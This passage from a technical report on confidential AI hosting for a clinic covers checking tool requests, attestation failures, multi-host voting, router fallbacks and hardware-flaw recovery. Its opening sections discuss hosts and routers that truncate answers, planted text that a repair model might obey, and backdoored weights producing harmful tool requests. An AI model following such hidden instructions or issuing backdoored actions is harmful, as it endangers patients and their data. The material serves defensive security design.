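If the host is honest, the program can discard a malformed answer and ask again. A malicious host might have written the answer to exploit a bug in the program that reads it, so the program should limit the answer's length and reject anything that doesn't fit the expected format. It shouldn't repair a broken tool request, because a wrong guess about the missing part could turn harmless text into an action. Asking another model to repair the request is also risky, since that model could follow instructions hidden in the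 text.

A router can also cut an answer short. For example, it could reduce "Stop the blood thinner three days before surgery" to "Stop the blood thinner", which is dangerous advice. In Wang and Tian's design, the client can display text as it arrives, but it should wait for a signed record that confirms the complete answer before taking any irreversible action, and should not act if the operator withholds the record.

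### Checking tool requests before they run

The clinic needs its own rules for tool requests, whatever it assumes about the host. Even an honest host can return a bad request caused by a model's mistake, planted text, or a backdoor in the weights. If the host is malicious, every answer is untrusted input, and the host may have written the tool request itself.

The rules should rely on facts the program already has. When a doctor opens a patient's file and asks for a referral letter, the program knows the doctor, the patient and the task before it contacts the model. It can then do the following:

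- Accept only the tools that this task needs. A referral letter doesn't require deleting a record.
- Fill in the patient's identity itself instead of taking it from the model's answer.
- Check the remaining values, such as addresses and appointment times, against the clinic's own data.
- Ask a person to approve anything irreversible, and show them the exact recipient and text instead of the model's description.

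Tools that only read data need limits as well, because the program sends their results back to the host in the next prompt. A malicious host could use a permitted tool to collect one patient's record after another. Restricting each task to one patient prevents this and also reduces what a curious host learns when the model looks up more than it needs.

These rules can't catch an answer that is valid but wrong. If a letter goes to the right consultant with ten times the right dose, every check passes. An attacker who knows the rules can also stay within them, as happened with the download gate in the study of 428 routers.

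### A rejected machine and a missing verdict

A host's evidence may fail a check for a harmless reason. The host may have installed an update before the clinic approved the update's measurement, or the clinic's own program may have made a mistake. *Make privacy claims from live evidence*, by the model-hosting company Chutes, says the company's service returns an error if the client's nonce is missing or has the wrong length. It also warns against the opposite mistake of treating evidence as verified because it has the expected format.

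Trying again is safe at this stage because the clinic hasn't sent any patient data. The GPU company io.net suggests in its *Verification guide* that clients retry with a new nonce. The clinic can also try other attested hosts, which is much less risky than failover among ordinary hosts because a host that fails the check never sees the note. Likewise, in *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for confidential AI services, if a compromised gateway sends a request to the wrong machine, the check fails before the client sends any readable text.

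If the clinic can't reach the verifier, it gets no evidence for or against the host. Cohere's proxy downloads approved policies from GitHub but installs them only after checking their signatures, so Cohere calls GitHub "an availability dependency rather than a trust dependency". GitHub could stop the proxy from getting a new policy but couldn't make it accept a false one. If the clinic fails closed, anyone who runs a service the check depends on can stop the clinic's assistant.

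### Why failing open cancels attestation

Most failures are probably accidents, so letting requests through anyway can seem reasonable. If the host is only curious, this exposes a limited number of requests, because the host doesn't cause failures deliberately. For example, if attested hosts are unavailable 2% of the time, about 20 of 1,000 daily requests would go to an unprotected host.

An attacker who can block the attested hosts or the verifier can raise that number to 1,000 by making every request fail open, without stealing a key or breaking any hardware. Attestation would then protect the clinic only from attackers who can't interrupt its traffic, and both its router and its host can interrupt it.

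A complete failure is more suspicious when there are more hosts. Suppose that at any moment there is a 0.1% chance that someone is blocking all the clinic's attested hosts. If the clinic has one host, which is down 2% of the time, an outage has about a 5% chance of being an attack. With three such hosts that fail independently, accidents almost never take down all of them at once, so an outage of all three has about a 99% chance of being an attack.

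These numbers are hypothetical, and a weakness shared by all three hosts would change them a lot. If the hosts depended on the same verifier, and it was down 0.1% of the time, the clinic would lose all three about 125 times as often. A complete failure would then be about as likely to be an accident as an attack.

Programs can also fail open by mistake. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) required that attempts to weaken the system's protection either make it fail closed or become publicly discoverable. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the system, and its report *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) describes a program that checked certain files against a transparency log before the main service started. When the reviewers altered a file, the check failed with an error, but the main service started anyway, and users had no way to tell.

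The developers had specified the order in which the two programs started, but a second setting, meant to make the service depend on the check, didn't take effect. Trail of Bits rated the problem as low severity, and Meta has fixed it. Ordinary tests would have missed it, because the system behaves correctly as long as the check passes. The reviewers recommended tests that alter each kind of file and confirm that the system refuses to start or that the user's device rejects it.

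### When failing closed does more harm

Suppose an unconscious patient arrives with a 200-page record, and the doctor wants the assistant to find any past reactions to anaesthetics. If the verifier is down and the clinic's system fails closed, the record stays secret but the doctor has to search it by hand. Many patients would prefer to risk disclosure.

The clinic should send the record without the usual protection if

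D > p × L

where D is the harm from waiting, L is the harm if someone misuses the record, and p is the chance of that, given that the protection has just failed. For a routine letter, D is close to zero because the letter can wait until tomorrow. In an emergency, D could be a death. The clinic shouldn't use the host's normal rate of misuse for p, since an attacker may have caused the failure.

An attacker who can cause an outage usually can't cause a medical emergency, so the exception should depend on the patient's condition and never on the type of error. A doctor could authorise one request for one patient. The program would record each exception, alert a colleague and allow at most five a day. An attacker who blocked the attested hosts all day would then get at most five notes instead of 1,000.

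A good objection even to this exception is that an unprotected host could change the answer as well as read the record, and a doctor in a hurry is less likely to notice. The request should therefore ask for something the doctor can check quickly, such as the page numbers of relevant entries, although a dishonest host could still leave out a relevant entry.

The clinic also needs a way to handle emergencies without the assistant. Cohere says its protected service doesn't remove the risk that the operator will stop the machine, so the clinic could lose the assistant during an emergency even if it always failed open.

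Failing closed too often can also weaken secrecy. Staff who can't use the assistant may paste notes into a public chatbot, which could be less private than any backup the clinic would have chosen.

### Options between open and closed

The clinic could keep a smaller open-weight model on its own server. This discloses nothing to any host and works without an internet connection, but the answers will probably be worse. An attacker who blocks the attested hosts can force the clinic to use this model, so the clinic should use it only for tasks it does well, such as summarising a note, and not for suggesting doses.

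Removing identifying details from a prompt works best when the question doesn't depend on the patient at all, such as whether two drugs interact.

The program could also turn off every tool that changes a record or sends a message whenever an answer comes from an unattested host. The doctor could still read the answer, and a malicious host couldn't use those tools. The host would still be able to see the prompt.

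If only the verifier is down, the clinic can rely on a recent verdict for a short time. *OpenPcc* also reuses verdicts to save time. *OpenPcc* reports that getting a new verdict took about 2.03 seconds, while the client needed only 1.53 milliseconds to check it. The prototype keeps each verdict for 300 seconds. If N requests share one verdict,

average attestation time per request = 2,032/N + 1.53 milliseconds

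For 1,000 requests, this comes to 3.6 milliseconds. A clinic that sent eight requests in five minutes would average about a quarter of a second.

If an outage starts at a random moment, a verdict valid for five minutes has two and a half minutes left on average. A longer expiry covers longer outages, but the clinic may then keep trusting a machine after someone has found it unsafe. An attacker who expects the verifier to reject the machine can also block the verifier to delay the rejection. The program therefore has to stop using a verdict when it expires, even if the outage continues. It also shouldn't use an old approval after the verifier has rejected the machine, or with a key that the approval didn't cover.

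An expiry works only if the client can tell how old the evidence is. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), WhatsApp's attestation reports before the audit contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client.

### Asking several hosts and comparing their answers

Failover doesn't help if the first host responds with a false answer. The clinic could instead ask several hosts and compare what they return. The number of hosts it needs to tolerate f faulty ones depends on how they fail:

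| Situation | Hosts needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty hosts only crash | f + 1 | At least one host still works, and any answer it gives is correct |
| Faulty hosts may lie, and the client compares identical outputs | 2f + 1 | At least f + 1 honest hosts agree, and f liars can't produce f + 1 matching answers |
| Faulty hosts may lie, and the hosts have to agree among themselves over an unreliable network | 3f + 1 | Any two groups large enough to make a decision share an honest host |

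The last result assumes partial synchrony, which means that the network may delay messages for an unknown time but eventually delivers them promptly. A group of n hosts has to be able to decide after n − f of them reply, because the other f may never do so. But the silent hosts may be honest and slow, while f of those that replied may be sending false messages. Any two sets of n − f hosts share at least n − 2f members. For at least one of these to be honest, n − 2f has to be greater than f, so n has to be at least 3f + 1. With three hosts, one of them dishonest, two sets of two might share only the dishonest host, which could send each set a different message.

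The clinic's program sends the request and selects the answer itself, so 2f + 1 hosts are enough. The clinic would need 3f + 1 hosts if, for example, several companies each ran a copy of its appointment system and had to agree on who got the last slot.

Voting makes false answers less likely but disclosure more likely. If each host again has a hypothetical 2% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least two of three are dishonest is about 0.12%. But all three hosts receive the note, so the chance that at least one dishonest host reads it rises from 2% to 5.9%. Voting is therefore better suited to a general question about drug interactions than to a patient's record.

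Honest hosts also have to give identical answers, and language models often don't, even with random sampling turned off. Suppose each honest host has a 50% chance of returning the most common wording and otherwise returns wording that no other host uses. Three honest hosts would produce at least two matching answers only half the time. If one of the three were lying, the two honest hosts would match a quarter of the time.

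Comparing short, fixed fields works better than checking whether whole answers are similar enough, because two letters can be nearly identical and still differ in the dose. The clinic's program could ask each host for only the drug's name, the dose and how often to take it, and require those fields to match exactly.

The hosts may also be less separate than they look, since three resellers may all buy from the same host, as in the reseller chains Crosley describes. If that host lied, all three votes would be false, and the clinic would again face a 2% risk while thinking it was 0.12%. Even if the three hosts were truly separate, a backdoor in weights they had all downloaded could make them all return the same harmful tool request, which would then pass the vote unanimously.

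### What routers and attested clients do by default

Routers usually try another host when one can't serve a request. By default, OpenRouter allows these fallbacks and permits hosts that may store prompts. According to Genkit's *OpenRouter plugin*, the documentation for a tool that connects applications to OpenRouter, a request fails if fallbacks are off and the chosen host can't serve it. OpenRouter also returns an error if the clinic rules out hosts that collect data and no other host is available. The clinic should therefore turn off fallbacks and rule out hosts that collect data.

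Some endpoints for Google's models may keep prompts for up to 90 days if a safety filter flags them, even when the request asks for zero retention. OpenRouter excludes these endpoints by default for enterprise accounts that require zero retention, but permits them for other accounts. A small clinic that used one of these models would also have to change this setting.

Clinics that run their own router can also monitor how often it switches hosts. LiteLLM's *Reliable completions* describes a label on each successful response that gives the number of fallbacks tried. A sudden rise in fallbacks could mean that a host is having problems or that someone is blocking it.

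Attested clients usually refuse to connect when a check fails. Cohere's proxy refuses if the evidence doesn't match its policy. Tinfoil, which hosts models in protected hardware, says its software raises an error and blocks all connections if the measurements don't match. By default, the software also requires signed statements, less than seven days old, that the software release and the platform are still current, though this feature is in beta. Harmless changes can also make a check fail. For example, if a customer updates a container (a packaged program) while connected to it through Tinfoil's command-line tool, the session ends with a certificate error.

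A client that fails closed can still have a lenient policy. *OpenPcc*'s prototype accepts Intel machines whose firmware status is "OutOfDate", meaning the platform has known vulnerabilities. Umbra, another attested client, accepts only "UpToDate" and "SWHardeningNeeded" by default, so it could reject a machine that the prototype accepts.

Refusing to connect can also lead users to turn off a check. Docs.rs' *venice-e2ee-proxy 0.1.1* documents a program that connects to the AI service Venice. This version can't fully verify the Intel or NVIDIA evidence, so it refuses to connect if the user requires full verification. Those users can connect only by dropping the requirement.

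An attested router may still send a request to a backup host that isn't attested. Phala's *Verify attestation* explains that the report for its gateway doesn't cover every host behind it, and that evidence for those hosts varies. If the gateway switched hosts after a failure, its own report could stay valid even if the new host protected the prompt less. Tinfoil's router runs in protected hardware and checks each model's machine before forwarding data to it.

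| Product | What it does after a failure | What the clinic should know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Tries one of the remaining hosts | By default, it may choose hosts that store prompts |
| LiteLLM | Retries, then uses the backups its operator has listed | The general backup list covers most kinds of error |
| Bifrost | Retries at one company, then switches to another | The switch discloses the prompt to a second company |
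| Cohere's proxy | Refuses the connection if attestation fails | It needs NVIDIA's or Intel's verification service |
| Tinfoil | Raises an error and opens no connection | Pinning a particular release is still in beta |
| *OpenPcc* prototype | Sends no prompt if a check fails | It accepts out-of-date firmware |
| Docs.rs' Venice proxy | Refuses if a required verifier is unavailable | This version lacks full hardware verification |

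### Choosing a response

The table sets out what the clinic should do under each assumption. The column for a malicious host also applies to a malicious router.

| Event | Honest host | Curious host | Malicious host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Retry with longer waits, then switch hosts. Reuse each action's identifier. | Keep trying the same host. Switch only if the work is urgent, and only to a host on the clinic's list. | Switch only to a host that passes the same checks. Investigate repeated failures. |
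| Malformed answer | Discard it and retry. | Discard it and retry at the same host. | Discard it without repairing it, and stop using the host if it happens again. |
| Strange tool request | Block it and look for a model error or planted text. | Block it, and limit what the tools send back to the host. | Block it, stop the task and keep the request as evidence. |
| Failed attestation | Ask the host about updates, and send nothing sensitive until it explains, because an intruder may have changed the software. | Send nothing. Retry with a new nonce or try another attested host. | Send nothing. Try another attested host and investigate. |
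| Unreachable verifier | Continue, and check the host when the verifier returns. | Use an unexpired verdict, then wait or use the local model. | Use an unexpired verdict, then stop or use the local model. Never fail open automatically. |
| No attested host available in a medical emergency | Use any host that the clinic believes is honest. | Let a doctor authorise one request, with as few details as possible. | Use the local model or work by hand. If a doctor authorises an exception, turn tools off and check the answer against the record. |

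## Restoring trust after a hardware flaw or a stolen key

The clinic's program has a set response to a failed attestation check. A flaw in the processor or a stolen attestation key is harder to handle, because every check may still pass. To restore trust, the chip maker has to change which reports count as valid, hosts have to update their machines, and verifiers have to reject the old versions.

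### How Intel replaces a faulty version

Intel calls this process TCB recovery. It has five steps:

1. Someone finds a flaw, and Intel prepares a fix, normally before telling the public.
2. Intel raises the security version number of the faulty component. This number rises only for security fixes, so it may stay the same when an update merely adds features.
3. On the day of disclosure, Intel publishes signed data listing the current security versions and starts issuing new certificates for attestation keys.
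4. The host installs the fix and downloads a new certificate. Each certificate covers one machine at one patch level.
5. Verifiers download the new data and stop rating machines without the fix as up to date.

The fourth step can take a host minutes or weeks. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, a host can fix some flaws by replacing the TDX module while customers' virtual machines keep running, if its hypervisor supports this. Other flaws require new startup firmware from the server's manufacturer and a restart.

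Intel began recoveries on 13 May 2025, 12 August 2025 and 10 February 2026. The February recovery required version 1.5.24 of the TDX module on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon servers. On 11 August, Intel (2026) disclosed that its own employees had found three more flaws in every version up to 1.5.28. Hosts running the version required in February therefore had to update again.

### What each status means

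Intel's verification gives each machine a status. The definitions below mostly follow Intel's *Platform TCB*, and the last column lists a suggested response for the clinic.

| Status | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "UpToDate" | The machine has the latest fixes, and no known advisory applies | Accept, if the verifier used recent data |
| "SWHardeningNeeded" | The firmware is current, but software in the TEE has to work around a flaw | Accept only software that a reviewer has confirmed contains the workaround |
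| "ConfigurationNeeded" | The firmware is current, but a hardware setting leaves a flaw open | Ask the host to change the setting, and refuse until then unless the flaw can't expose the clinic's data |
| "ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded" | Both of the above problems apply | Require both remedies |
| "OutOfDate" | The machine lacks a fix | Refuse, or accept until a fixed date if the flaw can't expose prompts |
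| "OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded" | The machine lacks a fix and has an unsafe setting | Refuse |
| "Revoked" | Intel has withdrawn its trust in the machine's keys or patch level | Always refuse, and review past sessions |

When the status is "SWHardeningNeeded", a verifier can't tell from Intel's data whether the software in the TEE contains the workaround, as Intel acknowledges. The clinic has to learn this from whoever reviewed the software and approved its measurement.

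The verifier's own code also needs updates. In the 2025 recoveries, Intel's verification library could omit some advisories from its results, although it reported the correct status. A clinic that decided which machines to reject only by checking for particular advisories could have accepted one it meant to reject. Intel fixed this in late 2025, then disclosed another flaw in August 2026 that made the library return too little detail (Intel, 2026).

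### AMD and NVIDIA

AMD's attestation reports contain version numbers, which the verifier compares with a minimum. The clinic has to raise this minimum after each relevant security bulletin. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, for example, lists the fixes and the values to require for each processor family.

Hosts sometimes need two updates to restore trust, as an earlier case shows. Google researchers found that an administrator could load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor works. They told AMD on 25 September 2024, and AMD disclosed the flaw in February 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). New microcode fixed the flaw, but AMD said that some machines also needed new SEV firmware to support attestation of the fix. Without the new firmware, an honest host might be unable to prove that it had installed the fix.

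On an NVIDIA GPU, an old driver or firmware version can match its own reference values, which proves that it is genuine but not that it is recent. The clinic should therefore set minimum versions for the GPU as well.

### Who chooses the grace period

Intel offers verifiers "early" or "standard" data. Early data reflects a recovery from the day of disclosure, while standard data, the default, reflects it 12 months later. Intel delays the standard data because immediate enforcement could cut off a large share of a service's users before their machines have the update.

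Twelve months is much longer than the time between recoveries. Between 10 February and 13 May 2026, the standard data still reflected the November 2024 recovery. A verifier using that data could rate a machine "UpToDate" even if the machine had none of the fixes from the next three recoveries.

The host could also exploit the overlap between versions of the data. Beekman (2025) explains in *Act now* that Intel's signature made several versions valid at once, and a verifier that relied only on this signature couldn't tell them apart. The overlap had grown from at most six weeks to 12 months, so a host could delay its updates for a year without the client noticing. Beekman's company, Fortanix, which sells confidential computing, reported this to Intel in September 2024. In April 2025, Intel began publishing signed numbers that identify the newest versions, but they help only if the verifier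 checks them.

A grace period gives hosts time to update, but a dishonest host can use that time to exploit a flaw that is now public. If the clinic sends 1,000 notes a day, a host that never updates could read up to 365,000 during a 12-month grace period and 14,000 during a two-week one. Intel normally publishes a flaw only once a fix is available, so two weeks seems reasonable for a flaw that exposes memory. The clinic can wait longer if the flaw only lets the host stop the service, since the host can do that anyway. Intel's August 2026 advisory covers both kinds of flaw under one identifier, so someone has to read it before choosing a grace period.

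When a vendor runs the verifier, the client may still be able to decide which out-of-date machines to accept. Intel Trust Authority applies each recovery immediately but lets customers set their own rules, such as a minimum date or a list of tolerable advisories. If a service returns only "pass" or "fail", its operator has already set the rule, and the clinic should ask what it is. A host that runs its own verifier can allow itself a year to install an update.

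The rule also needs careful wording. One of Intel's sample policies accepts an out-of-date machine for seven months after the date of its patch level. A machine whose patch level dated from 12 August 2025 would have passed until 12 March 2026, 30 days after the February recovery. If that recovery had come in April, the machine would have had no grace period.

Early enforcement can also reject machines by mistake. From mid-May 2025, Intel's early data listed a startup firmware update as required for some older Xeon servers when a simpler update should have been enough. Intel planned to correct this on 8 August, so for almost three months a strict client could have rejected servers that had the necessary fix.

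### Rollback to something that was once valid

A host can try to undo a recovery by going back to older firmware. Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, explains that a processor won't load microcode with a lower security version than the one it is running. If the host gets around this by restarting with old firmware, the attestation report should contain the lower version number. This protection fails if the host can forge the number, as Shen and Qin did on AMD's Milan processors.

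Software in a TEE can encrypt a file so that only that software can read it, then have the host store it. The host can't read or change the file, but it can return an older copy, which still decrypts correctly. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* therefore warns that software which saves state this way has to defend against such rollback.

Suppose the provider's key broker runs in a TEE on somebody else's server and saves its list of approved software there. On Tuesday, the provider removes a loader with a serious bug. If the host restores Monday's file, the broker will approve the faulty loader again and release the model's key to it. To prevent this, the broker can number each saved file and record the latest number somewhere the host can't change:

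accept the file only if its number = the latest recorded number

A number stored on the same disk wouldn't help, because the host could restore both together. A service that saves nothing between requests avoids the problem.

Firmware updates also don't protect old encrypted files. If a file's key depends on the firmware version, an attacker who kept a copy of the file could reinstall the old firmware, exploit its flaw and decrypt the copy. Re-encrypting the file with a new key protects only data saved from then on.

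### How Intel and others responded to TEE.fail

Updates can't protect existing processors from TEE.fail, an attack by Chuang and colleagues. New servers may not help either, because the attack works on Intel's Xeon 6 as well as the older fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons. Replacing hardware makes more sense when a flaw affects only older chips, such as AMD's Milan.

Hosts eventually have to replace old hardware anyway, because once a product reaches the end of its servicing life, Intel stops assessing it for new flaws and no longer gives it a positive attestation result. For a period before that, hosts may have to pay for fixes (Intel).

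Chuang and colleagues disclosed TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. They had built a bot that produced fake attestation reports, signed with a genuine key taken from an Intel machine. Intel updated its certificate revocation lists so that verifiers would reject the bot's reports. It told verifier operators to check that their copies of the lists were dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after the disclosure.

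The bot came with a sample verification tool that had an old copy of the list, and Intel warned that the tool would keep accepting the fake reports. Any other verifier with an outdated copy would have accepted them too, so how soon the clinic regained protection depended on its verifier as well as on Intel.

The key could be revoked because the researchers used it openly. A thief who used a key quietly against a few clients could escape notice for years. Intel asks people to report suspected misuse, but a client has no obvious reason to suspect a forged attestation report.

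A later recovery can retire a stolen key even if nobody knows it was stolen. The key's certificate lists the patch level at which it is valid, so the key becomes useless when verifiers require a higher level. The key keeps working until the grace period ends, and the recovery doesn't stop a thief who still has the machine and can extract its new key. It also works only if the recovery changes a version listed in the certificate. Intel bases the certificate on the versions of the processor's microcode and of the program that certifies attestation keys. The TDX module's version appears in the report instead, where the thief can enter any value.

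Several services responded by restricting which machines they accept:

- Phala says customers can verify that their work runs only on approved processors in verified data centres. It also says they can immediately detect and revoke hardware that someone has compromised or moved.
- Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, added support for a public registry of Google's servers. Each Intel attestation certificate contains an identifier for the machine, and a verifier can look it up to check whether the machine belongs to Google.
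- zkVerify (2025) reports that members of the Proof of Cloud alliance jointly attested five machines at two hosting companies, OVH and Leaseweb, for a shared registry.

The registries are useful because a thief who extracts a key from his own server can't give that key the identifier of a Google server. Phala's claim of immediate detection is more doubtful. An interposer needn't change the machine's identifier or its reports, so someone on site would have to notice the tampering.

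A machine's key may also have been stolen before the machine reached the data centre. Elod raised this possibility on Intel's forum in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*. An attacker could extract the key from a processor, sell the processor second-hand, and use the key months or years later. Elod asked whether Intel could issue new keys, and whether inspecting the machine and then locking it up would be enough to restore trust. Nobody had replied by 29 November 2025. A cautious registry would therefore accept only processors with a known history since manufacture.

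### Which notes an attacker may have read

After Intel or AMD announces a flaw, the clinic needs to work out which patients' notes might have leaked. The period at risk starts when the clinic first used a vulnerable machine, which may be years before the announcement. It ends when the host installed the fix or the clinic stopped using the machine.

The clinic can make this estimate only if it kept the evidence from each session, including firmware versions and certificates, and not just the verifier's "pass". Suppose it sent 1,000 notes a day, divided equally among four machines, and one of them lacked the fix for 20 days. It would have 5,000 notes to review, the most that the flaw on that machine could have exposed. Attestation records don't show whether anyone exploited the flaw.

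If a key is stolen and Intel revokes its certificate, the clinic can search for every session that relied on that certificate. The attestation reports from those sessions may be genuine or forged, and the clinic can't tell which, because the thief's signature is as valid as the machine's. Even a year of valid reports is therefore no evidence that every claim in them was true. A dated public log can help an auditor a little, since a thief can't have forged a report logged before he could have had the key.

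Temporary keys limit how many past sessions an attacker can decrypt. In the clinic's exchange, the virtual machine makes a new key pair for each nonce. If it deletes the private key afterwards, an attacker who has recorded a year of encrypted traffic and then breaks into the machine can decrypt only the sessions whose keys are still in memory. With one long-term key, the attacker could decrypt all 365,000 notes. Stealing an attestation key doesn't let an attacker decrypt recorded traffic, because that key signs reports and doesn't encrypt prompts.

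This protection has two gaps. An attacker who was already reading the machine's memory saw each note as it arrived. The serving software may also have kept results from earlier prompts for reuse, so reviewers should check how long it keeps them.

| What leaked | What its owner can do | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | Have the chip maker revoke it, and review the sessions that relied on it | Notes that clients sent to the thief before revocation |
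| Temporary session key | End the session and make a new key | The contents of that session |
| Password in a prompt | Change it and search the logs for misuse | Anything the thief has already done with it |
| Patient's note | Tell the patient, and the regulator where the law requires it | The patient's privacy |
| Model weights | Secure the next model, and use any watermark to trace copies | Control over the copied model |

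Revoking certificates and changing keys can't undo the theft of a model's weights, because the thief can use the stolen copy without a key. For the provider of the hospital's closed model, fixing the hardware therefore protects only models that the provider hasn't yet delivered to a vulnerable machine.
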